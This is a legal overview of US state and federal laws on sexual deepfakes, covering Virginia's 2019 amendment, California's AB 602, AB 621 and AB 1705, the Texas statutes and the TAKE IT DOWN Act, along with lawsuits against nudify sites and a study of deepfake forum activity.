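# US state laws against sexual deepfakes, from Virginia's 2019 amendment onward

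## Virginia's 2019 amendment and the spread of state laws

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered with software, that falsely shows a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act. Typically the face is the depicted person's and the body is someone else's or is artificial. Sexual deepfakes date from about 2017. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), a tracker of state bills, cites researchers who counted 113,000 new deepfake images on 35 explicit websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54% more than in all of 2022. Most victims are women and children, according to the *Tracker*, a similar list from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

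State legislatures have written most of the American law on sexual deepfakes, and Virginia's acted first. In 2019 it expanded its existing intimate-image law, commonly known as a "revenge porn" law, which banned sharing real nude or sexual images of a person without consent. At the time, 41 states and Washington, D.C., had such laws, according to *Virginia General Assembly Expands Revenge Porn Law*, a report that March in the Burke Connection, a local newspaper.

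It was doubtful whether these laws covered fakes. Virginia's original wording, in the Virginia Code's *§ 18.2-386.2. Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2014), applied to an image "created by any means whatsoever", but the image had to depict "another person who is totally nude" or partly undressed. A defendant who had pasted a coworker's face onto a stranger's body could argue that the nude person was the stranger. This was a serious defense, because courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The laws were also based on the idea that the offender had exposed something private and true, which a fake does not do. Public Citizen observed, while states were debating their bills, that people often assume the law already protects them from this abuse, but without new legislation "that is generally not the case".

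A state that wants to close the gap can create a crime, a right to sue, or both. In a criminal case, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt. If convicted, the defendant may go to jail, pay a fine to the state and carry a criminal record. A right to sue lets the depicted person bring a civil claim without a prosecutor. The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or a court order, such as one to take the image down. But the plaintiff has to find out who made the image, usually has to hire a lawyer, and may win a judgment against someone who has no money.

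Neither kind of law does much against the websites where the images circulate, because a federal law, Section 230, shields online services from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. California's law on election deepfakes, for example, ordered large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In 2025, federal judge John Mendez relied on Section 230 to permanently bar the state from enforcing that law against X Corp. and the video site Rumble, according to *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* (2026), from the nonprofit political encyclopedia Ballotpedia. He did not decide the free-speech arguments against the law. Because of Section 230, state laws on sexual deepfakes have mostly targeted the individual who makes or posts the image.

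### What a Virginia prosecutor has to prove

The crime now stands in the Code of Virginia's *§ 18.2-386.2. Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*. A conviction requires proof of all of the following:

- The defendant maliciously disseminated or sold a photograph, video or other image.
- The defendant did so "with the intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate".
- The image depicts another person who is totally nude, or undressed enough to expose the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast. Since 2024 an obscene image that exposes none of these also counts.
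- The defendant knew, or had reason to know, that he had no license or authorization to share or sell the image.

It is rarely hard to prove that the defendant knew or had reason to know they lacked permission, since few people who pass around a fake nude could claim to have it. Malice is harder to prove, but in Virginia's criminal law it means roughly doing a wrongful act on purpose and without excuse, or out of ill will, and a person who knowingly posts a fake nude of a coworker would often meet that description. The hardest element is the intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The prosecutor has to show that the defendant intended that result, usually by inference from messages, threats or the history between the two people. Showing that the depicted person felt harassed, or that anyone could have predicted it, is not enough.

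Virginia's 2019 amendment covers fakes through its definition of "another person". The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019), defines the term to include someone whose image the maker used in creating, adapting or modifying a picture. The maker must have intended to depict an actual person, so a chance resemblance is not a crime, and that person must be recognizable by face, likeness or some other distinguishing characteristic. Delegate Marcus Simon, a Democrat from Fairfax, sponsored the bill that added the definition, HB 2678. He explained in the Burke Connection that an abuser no longer had to possess a nude photograph, because "all you have to have are pictures of their face". The bill became law in March 2019 and took effect on July 1.

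The enacted act does not use the phrase "falsely created", so prosecutors do not have to prove that an image is fake. The statute covers both genuine and doctored photographs of the victim. It does not exempt fakes that are labeled, though a label might be relevant to the defendant's intent. It is less clear whether the statute covers images that a generator produces from a typed name, with no photograph supplied by the user, because it is debatable whether the maker has "used" the person's image. A court would still have some room to cover such images because the definition is introduced by the word "includes".

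In 2024 the legislature amended the statute again with HB 926, the Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2024). The bill took effect on July 1 of that year and added the clause on obscene images without exposed nudity. Until then, the crime did not cover a fake that showed someone in a sexual act with the relevant body parts out of frame. Such a picture now counts if it meets Virginia's definition of obscenity, which is a demanding standard.

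The offense is a Class 1 misdemeanor, punishable by up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. Prosecutors must bring the case within five years of the offense or one year of when the victim discovered it or should have, whichever is later. They can also choose where to bring it. In *Morehead v. Commonwealth*, which involved real photographs, a man in Virginia Beach put nude pictures of his estranged wife on a website and emailed her the links, which she opened in James City County. According to *New Tort Law in Virginia Redressing the Nonconsensual Creation and Dissemination* (2025), an article from the Virginia law firm Pender & Coward, the court allowed the prosecution to go ahead in James City County.

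Virginia's 2019 amendment does not criminalize making a fake nude and keeping it, because its definition applies only to the dissemination offense. Virginia has a separate crime of creating intimate images, § 18.2-386.1, but the leading case that Pender & Coward describe under that statute involved a man who secretly filmed a real woman. Michigan went further in August 2025 and made it illegal to create AI-generated sexual imagery of a person without written consent, as 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* reported.

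The statute also does not cover anyone who shares a fake for a reason other than to coerce, harass or intimidate, such as sexual interest, showing off or profit. It does mention sale, but a person who sells fakes of actors to strangers purely for the money may not intend to harass anybody. The narrow scope helps the state in one way, because a crime limited to malicious and targeted conduct is easier to defend against free-speech objections.

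The third exclusion, in Subsection B, protects online services from responsibility for content that another person supplied. Section 230 would usually give them the same protection under federal law.

The depicted person can also sue. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.01-40.4. Civil action for unlawful creation of image of another*, in force since 2017, anyone injured by conduct that the criminal statute prohibits may recover compensatory damages, punitive damages and attorney fees, even if the state never files charges. The plaintiff must sue within two years of the last violation, their 18th birthday or the date of discovery, whichever comes latest. Because the claim is tied to the crime, the 2019 definition should extend it to fakes. The plaintiff must also prove the malice and purpose that the crime requires, but only to the lower civil standard. Virginia sets no statutory damages, a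 sum fixed by law that a winning plaintiff can take instead of proving actual losses, and Pender & Coward warn that these cases are hard to value because so few have been decided.

### A fake nude sent as a joke

Suppose a student uses an app to make a fake nude of an adult classmate and sends it to three friends as a joke. Most elements of the Virginia offense are easy to establish. The app used the classmate's photograph, the student meant to depict the classmate, and the friends recognize the face. The picture shows full nudity, and the student knew he or she had no permission. Sending it to three people is probably dissemination, because the statute sets no minimum audience.

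A prosecutor would have trouble proving that the student acted in order to coerce, harass or intimidate anyone if the student wanted to amuse three friends and assumed that the classmate would never find out. The prosecutor could argue that the joke was itself a form of harassment, and the case would be much stronger with added facts such as a recent quarrel, a caption urging the friends to pass the picture on, or a copy sent to the classmate. Without such facts, a conviction looks unlikely.

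A lawsuit by the classmate would face the same obstacle but have a somewhat better chance, because the standard of proof is lower. Making the picture was not a crime under this section, and nothing in the section is aimed at the company behind the app. If one of the friends forwards the image, whether that is a crime depends on that friend's own purpose. If the classmate had been 17, the laws on sexual images of minors would apply, and those work quite differently.

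### From one state to 48

Other states soon followed, many by amending their existing intimate-image laws as Virginia had. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a list of state statutes, includes such amendments in Hawaii in 2021 and Indiana in 2024, and a separate deepfake statute in Louisiana. The great majority of the laws are recent. MultiState counted 29 laws on explicit deepfakes passed by 22 states in 2024 alone.

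The steepest rise came in 2025. The number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes went from 32 in January to 45 by July 10, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). By July 2026 it had reached 48, Ryan reported for Ballotpedia in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026). The two exceptions were Ohio and New Mexico, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

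It would be a mistake to read the 48 as 48 states that protect adults. Ballotpedia counts any law on deepfakes that show explicit sexual acts or similar content, and that takes in laws on AI-generated CSAM, which is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI, whether it shows a real child or an invented one. A state can join the list with a measure like South Dakota's of 2024, which added computer-generated content to its child pornography statutes and gave an adult victim nothing. Only 36 of the 48 have laws on both adults and children, according to Ryan, so in the other twelve one of the two groups is missing. (Ballotpedia's own page from January 2026 put the number with both at eighteen. That is hard to square with the 33 it had reported six months earlier and looks like an error.)

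Ballotpedia's count also starts in 2019 by design. States have had laws on computer-generated images of minors since the 1990s, but Ballotpedia leaves out those passed before the word "deepfake" entered state bills. When 404 Media called Michigan the 48th state in 2025, the figure covered deepfake laws of every kind, including those on elections. In an earlier tally limited to depictions of adults, Public Citizen found 21 states with either a crime or a right to sue, according to Tech Policy Press' *US States Struggle to Define Deepfakes and Related Terms*.

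Academic reviews of the bills have found little uniformity. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analyzed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and described a fragmented approach, with most bills on political or sexual content. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) focused on criminal law and identified 89 measures enacted in 41 states between January 2018 and May 2025, on subjects ranging from child abuse material to fraud. It found that definitions and scope varied significantly.

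The early statutes best show the mix of criminal and civil approaches. According to MultiState, California's 2019 law and Illinois's 2023 laws gave victims civil remedies but set no criminal penalty, while Texas, New York and Minnesota created criminal offenses. But sorting the laws bill by bill can mislead, because HB 2678 amended only a criminal statute when Virginians could already sue under the 2017 law.

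A dispute over who should be able to sue has held up legislation in Ohio. In March 2026, Ohio law still did not cover AI-generated child pornography. A bill to change that, SB 163, had the support of the attorney general and local prosecutors and no public opponents, but the dispute kept it stuck in committee, according to *The question of who has standing to sue is holding up Ohio* (Evans, 2026). *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that in November the state still had no substantial AI regulation and was unlikely to pass any before the end of the year.

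New Mexico does not appear to have passed a law since the summer either, but on December 1, 2026, its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX over xAI's chatbot Grok. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) describes the 83-page complaint, which alleges that Grok generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of New Mexicans, and that this violated the state's consumer-protection laws.

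## California's right to sue, from AB 602 to AB 621

In 2019, the same year Virginia amended its criminal statute, California passed AB 602, which lets people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue without proving a crime or an intent to harass. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sponsored the bill, partly in response to deepfakes of celebrities. Making a deepfake took considerable technical skill at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a staff analysis of a later bill. The right to sue is in the California Civil Code's *Section 1708.86* (2019), which took effect on January 1, 2020.

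### What AB 602 required

Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019), what a plaintiff had to prove depended on the defendant's role:

- Someone who created a sexual deepfake and intentionally disclosed it was liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the depicted person had not consented to its creation or disclosure.
- Someone who intentionally disclosed a deepfake that another person had made was liable only if they actually knew that the depicted person had not consented to its creation.

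The stricter test for people who only shared a deepfake protected anyone who reposted a clip and honestly believed the performer had agreed to it. Neither rule applied to a person who made a deepfake and showed it to nobody.

To consent, the depicted person must knowingly and voluntarily sign a plain-language agreement that describes, in general terms, the sexual material and the work it will appear in. They can withdraw consent by written notice within three business days, unless they had at least 72 hours to review the terms before signing or their lawyer, agent or manager approved the agreement in writing. These rules suit film contracts. In most cases of abuse, nobody asked for consent, so the defendant has no signed agreement.

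The law exempts people who disclose a deepfake while reporting a crime, doing police work or taking part in court proceedings. It also exempts material that is a matter of legitimate public concern, has political or newsworthy value, or is commentary or criticism that the state or federal constitution protects. A deepfake is not newsworthy merely because the person it depicts is famous. A disclaimer that the depicted person took no part is not a defense.

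A winning plaintiff who had suffered harm could recover the defendant's profits from the deepfake, punitive damages and attorney fees, and could ask for a court order. The plaintiff could also recover either proven losses, including emotional distress, or statutory damages, which AB 602 set at $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Malice means intending harm or behaving despicably in knowing disregard of the depicted person's rights. A single statutory award covers all the unauthorized acts in the case that involve the same work, so a video that the defendant posted on ten sites counts once.

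California's law has a clear advantage over Virginia's for the adult classmate whose fake nude a student sent to three friends as a joke. The student's motive does not matter, and the student plainly should have known that the classmate had not consented. But AB 602 covered only material from an "audiovisual work", and a still picture is arguably not one. It also defined "disclose" as to "publish, make available, or distribute to the public", and three friends would not ordinarily count as the public. The classmate could argue that "publish" should have the same meaning as in libel law, where showing a statement to one other person is enough. California has since added still images to the law but has not changed the definition of "disclose".

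### The trouble with suing

A right to sue is of little use if the plaintiff cannot find the defendant. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that victims had found "virtually no legal recourse", partly because it is almost impossible to determine which website generated an image. A plaintiff has three years to sue from when they discovered the deepfake or should have discovered it, and under the statute's wording that period starts even if they don't know who made it.

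A plaintiff can recover attorney fees only by winning, and only if the defendant can pay. Even plaintiffs who can identify a wealthy defendant may face a long preliminary fight. Four people who say that Grok generated sexualized images of them brought a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in San José. They have had to oppose the company's attempt to move the case to Texas and fight to remain anonymous, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

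A public lawyer does not face all of these obstacles. In August 2024 Chiu's office sued the operators of 16 of the world's most-visited nudify websites. AB 602 did not expressly let public prosecutors sue, so the city relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice that breaks another statute counts as "unlawful". The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the operators broke § 1708.86, California's intimate-image laws and a federal law on disclosing intimate images. It also alleges that operators whose sites undressed children broke obscenity and child pornography laws. The city seeks $2,500 per violation and an order that domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors stop serving the sites.

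The defendants are hard for a California court to reach because they include companies registered in Florida, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, and individuals living in Illinois, Estonia, Spain and China. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that Chiu had "an uphill battle", but that the city might get some sites taken offline if their operators ignored the suit. It could then win by default and obtain orders affecting domain registrars.

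The suit has had some success. In May 2025 the court approved a settlement in which Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and never again operate a website that creates nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. By then, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or unavailable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some registrars and registries had cooperated voluntarily. Chiu told Mantzarlis that the number of sites offline or unavailable in the state had risen to 11 by February 2026. The city had served eight defendants and settled with two, expected default judgments against at least three companies, and was still trying to serve the defendant in China. But the $100,000 went to the city rather than the people in the pictures,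 and a site blocked in California may still work elsewhere.

These results also have not settled whether the operators have a good defense. Legal experts warned that the litigation might bring wider First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). One defendant, Richard Tang, invoked Section 230 and argued that the tool was protected speech, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He later became the second defendant to settle.

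### How AB 621 widened the law

Chiu then sponsored AB 621, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to rewrite § 1708.86. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) removed references to a "performance" and made clear that still images count. A person who only shares a deepfake is now liable if they reasonably should have known that the depicted person did not consent, so a friend who forwards the classmate's picture could be sued too. Consent is no defense if the defendant knew or should have known that the depicted person was a minor when the deepfake was made.

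AB 621's larger change is to treat anyone who owns, operates or controls a "deepfake pornography service" as having created and intentionally disclosed the images. The law defines such a service as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. It also presumes that the operator knew the depicted person did not consent, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. Terms of service that forbid nonconsensual images are no defense. San Francisco had alleged that two popular sites claimed to require consent but accepted any picture.

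The legislature declared that the old law already covered these services. That helps the city's pending case, which concerns conduct before 2026, although a court does not have to accept that reading. The limit to services with this "primary purpose" matters more for future cases. A general-purpose chatbot that can also undress people in images falls outside the presumption, so a plaintiff would have to prove its operator's role and knowledge.

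AB 621 also allows suits against anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and disclosure of a sexual deepfake. This provision addresses the difficulty of suing operators who hide abroad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that fly-by-night entities often run nudify sites from places beyond the reach of California law, while legitimate companies such as payment processors provide services the sites need.

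A depicted person or public prosecutor can send one of these suppliers evidence that its services enable the ongoing operation of a deepfake pornography service that is breaking the law. If the supplier does not take all necessary steps to stop providing those services within 30 days, the law presumes that it is liable. A court can extend the deadline to protect a police investigation. The notice must name the deepfake service, describe in general terms what the supplier provides to it and include contact details. If the supplier prominently displays a customer-service email address or other designated channel, the notice must go there.

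The rule is easier for a prosecutor to use than for a victim, who may not know which site made the picture. AB 621 also does not define what it means to enable a service's operation, so it is unclear how many kinds of company the rule covers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 categories of technology behind these images, including payment processors, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. The rule seems to cover a payment company that collects a nudify site's fees, but it is less clear whether it covers a search engine that lists the site.

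In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found several nudify apps and advertisements for them in Apple's and Google's app stores, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1705 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026) reports that the city told both companies that July to remove such apps, and that an official estimated Apple and Google had probably made millions of dollars in fees from them.

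Statutory damages still start at $1,500 but can now reach $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The attorney general, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the section itself, without proving that any depicted person suffered actual harm. They can win $25,000 per violation (ten times the amount under the Unfair Competition Law), or $50,000 with malice.

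### Objections to AB 621

California Civil Liberties Advocacy supported the bill's general aim but warned that the bill might face legal challenges over free speech, platform liability and the scope of enforcement. The group asked for changes to avoid chilling speech or placing unintended burdens on service providers.

To answer free speech concerns, the committee's staff quoted Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar who had reviewed a bill identical to AB 602 in 2019. Chemerinsky argued that speech on purely private matters gets less First Amendment protection, and concluded that the bill raised no constitutional concern. The staff added that nobody appeared to have challenged AB 602 in more than five years, and that no state's "revenge porn" law had ultimately been struck down. These points are decent evidence that the claim against a person who makes and posts a deepfake is constitutional.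 They are weaker evidence for the new claims against suppliers, because neither AB 602 nor Chemerinsky's review covered such claims and the "revenge porn" cases involved real pictures.

The staff considered Section 230 separately for nudify sites and their suppliers. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, but a nudify site generates the fake picture itself, so it probably gets no protection. An operator could still argue that it merely offers a neutral tool and that the user makes the picture. The federal appeals court for California has said that a site offering neutral tools keeps its protection unless it contributes materially to the illegality. The staff expected the answer for suppliers to vary from case to case, and pointed to decisions that denied protection to companies for their own conduct, including one about platforms that processed payments for illegal casino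 apps. AB 621 exempts any conduct that Section 230 protects, as well as internet providers that merely carry other people's content.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), TechNet, a technology trade group, had won amendments that limited the 30-day rule to ongoing services and clarified what counts as sufficient notice. It still opposed letting individuals and prosecutors sue a company for failing to cut off a customer within 30 days. Chiu argued for the bill on the grounds that existing law let "enablers of bad actors" profit with impunity and that the available penalties were too small to deter anyone. That argument explains why a city would want the rule, but it does not address the risk that a cautious company will drop a lawful customer after a mistaken notice.

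### The crime and the 2026 law on pornographic websites

California also added a criminal offense in 2024, when SB 926 created Penal Code § 647(j)(4). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it covers someone who intentionally creates and distributes a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer would take for authentic. The defendant must have known, or should have known, that distributing the image would cause serious emotional distress, and the person depicted must actually suffer that distress. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to harass, so the student who sent a fake nude as a joke is more exposed to prosecution than in Virginia. But the offense is not complete if the classmate never learns of the picture and so suffers no distress.

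AB 621's presumptions concern services that create deepfakes. Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1705, dealt with the sites where people post them. It became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1705* (2026), after a similar bill stalled in a Senate committee the year before. It should take effect in January 2027, the usual date for a California bill without an urgency clause.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1705* (2026), requires sites that display user-uploaded sexual content to take ordinary care to keep out nonconsensual images and images of minors. Before uploading, users must certify under penalty of perjury that everyone shown was an adult and consented both to being depicted and to the upload. The site must verify the user's email address and keep the records for seven years. A depicted person who suffers harm can recover the greater of actual damages or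 up to $75,000 in statutory damages per violation. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, and each full day that an image stays up is a separate violation.

Opponents, including TechNet, said the definition of a pornographic website was too broad because it could cover a social network that allows pornographic uploads. The law may also be vulnerable under Section 230 because it makes sites liable for what their users post and, unlike AB 621, has no exemption for conduct that federal law protects.

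### The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act

Between AB 602 and AB 621, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was signed on May 19, 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. If the person depicted is an adult, the crime excludes material that they voluntarily exposed or that is a matter of public concern. The Senate Judiciary Committee also lists intent to cause harm as an element, but the Act covers publication that actually causes harm as well. If the person depicted is a minor, the prosecutor must prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse sexual desire.

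Since May 2026 the Act has also required covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. For a depicted person who mainly wants the image removed, a request is far more practical than a lawsuit because it is free and doesn't require them to know who made the image.

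The Act does not expressly displace state laws on sexual deepfakes, so state crimes and rights to sue appear to remain in force alongside it. State law still matters most for compensation, because the Act does not let the depicted person sue for money and an older federal right to sue over intimate images does not expressly cover digital fakes. A bill to extend that right to digital fakes was pending in Congress in June 2026.

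### Did the federal law reduce deepfakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after two events. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on May 5 after a critical service provider cut it off. The researchers tracked posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other sites, which they didn't name to avoid sending them visitors.

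To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they compared each deepfake forum with a weighted mix of other pornography forums on the same site, whose combined activity had closely matched the deepfake forum's before the events. The estimated effect is the difference in activity afterward. To test whether that difference could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other forums, as if the events had affected that one instead.

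| Forum | Extra posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 102.7 | 0.020 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294.2 | 0.100 |

The number of newly active contributors also rose, by 111.2 a week on Website A and 11.1 a week on Website B. Two other categories on Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change. The 4chan p-value of 0.100 was the lowest the test could produce with only ten forums to compare. Of 1,000 sampled opening posts on the 4chan board, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

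The study is good evidence that the two events did not scare people away from these three sites. It is less clear that they caused the increase. Activity on Website A began to climb in March, around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. The study also cannot separate the effect of the House vote from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes, whose users may have moved to these sites. Its data end about eight months before the 48-hour removal duty began, so it cannot show whether that duty works.

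The forum counts are even less informative about state laws. Many states passed their first laws on sexual deepfakes during the same months, but the researchers didn't know where the users lived. The counts also can't show whether depicted people are winning money or court orders. The closest lesson for California is that losing one service provider was enough to close MrDeepfakes, though posting continued elsewhere. AB 621's 30-day rule might not apply to the suppliers of a site that mainly shares deepfakes, because it covers suppliers of services that mainly create them.

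## Texas and the state laws on images of minors

Texas relied mainly on criminal law. In 2023 it created a separate crime for sexual deepfakes instead of amending its intimate-image law as Virginia had. The act, *S.B. No. 1361*, covered only videos created "with the intent to deceive". It did not cover still images, the usual form of fake nudes, and arguably did not cover videos whose makers never pretended they were real.

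The legislature rewrote the crime two years later. The governor vetoed one bill, HB 449, in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *TX HB449* (2025), but a parallel bill, SB 441, took effect that September.

### What a Texas prosecutor has to prove

Texas Penal Code § 21.165 makes it a crime to knowingly produce or electronically distribute a sexual deepfake without the depicted person's effective consent, according to the current text in Justia's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025). The image must look authentic to a reasonable person, so a crude collage does not count. It must also show the depicted person either with intimate parts that are computer-generated or someone else's, or in sexual conduct that never happened.

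In Texas, consent is valid only if the depicted person knowingly and voluntarily signed a plain-language agreement that describes the deepfake in general terms. California has a similar rule, but Texas, unlike California, sets no period in which the signer can withdraw. A label or disclaimer is not a defense.

Texas does not require a purpose to harm, harass or deceive. Unlike California's criminal law, it also does not require the depicted person to suffer distress. So the student who made a fake nude of an adult classmate and sent it to three friends as a joke would have little defense. Producing the picture is enough, so the student would have committed the crime even before sending it. A friend who forwards it also distributes it, though it is less clear what that friend must know. The statute requires the defendant to produce or distribute the picture knowingly, but does not specify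 whether the defendant must also know that it is fake or that the classmate did not consent.

The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. A second conviction is a third-degree felony, with two to ten years in prison. The court must also order a convicted defendant to pay for the victim's psychological, financial or reputational harm. Threatening to make or share a deepfake is a separate, lesser crime, and for that one the prosecutor does have to prove intent to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate.

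The developer of a publicly available AI tool has a defense if its terms forbade these images and it took technical steps to prevent them, such as filtering the output. This defense suggests the legislature thought a developer might count as a producer of the image.

### Lawsuits and the duties of tool operators

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* also created a right to sue, but the plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended to harm them, that the deepfake did cause harm, and that it revealed their identity. The classmate in the joke example would probably lose such a lawsuit, even though the conduct is plainly a crime.

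Texas plaintiffs do have some advantages. They can use a pseudonym as of right, and they have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever is later, far longer than California allows.

SB 441 also lets people depicted in deepfakes sue the owner of a nudify tool, a website that recklessly facilitates deepfakes for payment, or a company that recklessly processes those payments. In each case, the defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the depicted person did not consent. A website is also liable if it fails to remove a deepfake within 72 hours of a request. The removal rule is open to a Section 230 challenge, as is California's 2026 law on pornographic websites.

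A second 2025 act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, regulates companies that offer the public a tool for making sexual images of recognizable people. These companies must check that each user is at least 18 and ensure that anyone whose face and body they use as a source is an adult who consented. A company is exempt from both duties if it bans such images in its terms and takes technical steps to limit them. The act therefore mainly affects nudify tools, since most general-purpose image generators can qualify for the exemption.

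Its penalties are less well drafted. A company can owe up to $10,000 for each day it violates "the age verification requirements", and up to $250,000 more if minors get access to sexual material as a result. No amount is tied to the consent rule, so a company that checked its users' ages but let them make nude images of strangers without consent could argue that it owes nothing.

### If the classmate is 16

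If the classmate is 16 and everything else stays the same, the offense under § 21.165 becomes a third-degree felony, even for a first offender. The picture may also fall under Texas's child pornography law, § 43.26, under which the depicted person's consent is irrelevant and merely possessing an image is a crime. If that law applies, each friend who knowingly keeps the picture commits a felony.

Until 2023 it was uncertain whether Texas Penal Code § 43.26 covered fakes. It applied to images of a child engaging in sexual conduct, and a defendant could argue that the body belonged to an adult. HB 2700 closed that gap by extending the law to any image of a recognizable child made from a picture of that child, including with AI. Public.Law's *Tex. Penal Code Section 43.26* dates the change to September 1, 2023.

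Section 43.26 still covers only pictures that show "sexual conduct", which Texas defines to include a lewd exhibition of the genitals, anus or female breast. Nudity is not automatically lewd. Courts look at factors such as the pose and the focus of the picture, so a fake of a girl standing undressed might fall outside § 43.26 and still be a felony under § 21.165.

Two 2025 acts covered images of children who do not exist, which HB 2700 had not. The first was SB 1621, which the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) calls a "delete-and-re-write" of the child pornography statute. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1621* (2025), separates images of a real child, altered or not, from images of a "computer-generated child" whom a reasonable person would find virtually indistinguishable from a real one. The penalties are lower when the child is computer-generated.

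SB 1621 also lets prosecutors charge an image as one of a real child without identifying the child, and presumes that the child is real unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. These provisions are meant for cases where nobody can tell a photograph from a generated image. The presumption may conflict with the Constitution, which requires the state to prove every element of a crime. Texas jurors are told that they may follow such a presumption but don't have to, which reduces that risk.

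The second act, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20*, created § 43.235, which bans possessing, viewing or promoting obscene material that appears to show a child in sexual activity, whether it is a photograph, a cartoon or an AI image. A work is legally obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. SB 20 also makes it a crime to use a real child's image with the intent to train an AI model to produce child pornography. A developer who collected such images by accident would not have that intent.

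The basic penalties for a first offense are these:

| Texas crime | Image | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| § 21.165, making or sharing | Realistic fake of a real adult | Up to 1 year in jail |
| § 21.165, making or sharing | Realistic fake of a real minor | 2 to 10 years |
| § 43.26, possessing | Real child, including altered images | 2 to 10 years |
| § 43.26, promoting | Real child, including altered images | 2 to 20 years |
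| § 43.26, possessing | Realistic invented child | 180 days to 2 years |
| § 43.26, promoting | Realistic invented child | 2 to 10 years |
| § 43.235, possessing or promoting | Obscene image of an apparent child, even a cartoon | 180 days to 2 years |

"Promoting" includes giving or sending an image to someone, so the student who sent one picture to three friends could in principle face up to 20 years in prison.

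### Where other states draw the line

Florida also treats images of invented children separately. Its 2024 statute, § 827.072, covers images of a fictitious person whom a reasonable viewer would take for a real minor engaged in sexual conduct. Creating or knowingly possessing such an image is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Florida's older child pornography law covers altered images of identifiable minors.

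Louisiana instead passed a deepfake law, R.S. 14:73.13, which since 2023 has made it a crime to create or possess a deepfake of a minor in sexual conduct, with up to 20 years in prison. It defines a deepfake mainly as a false record of what an individual said or did. That definition fits a real child whose face someone has used much better than a child who never existed.

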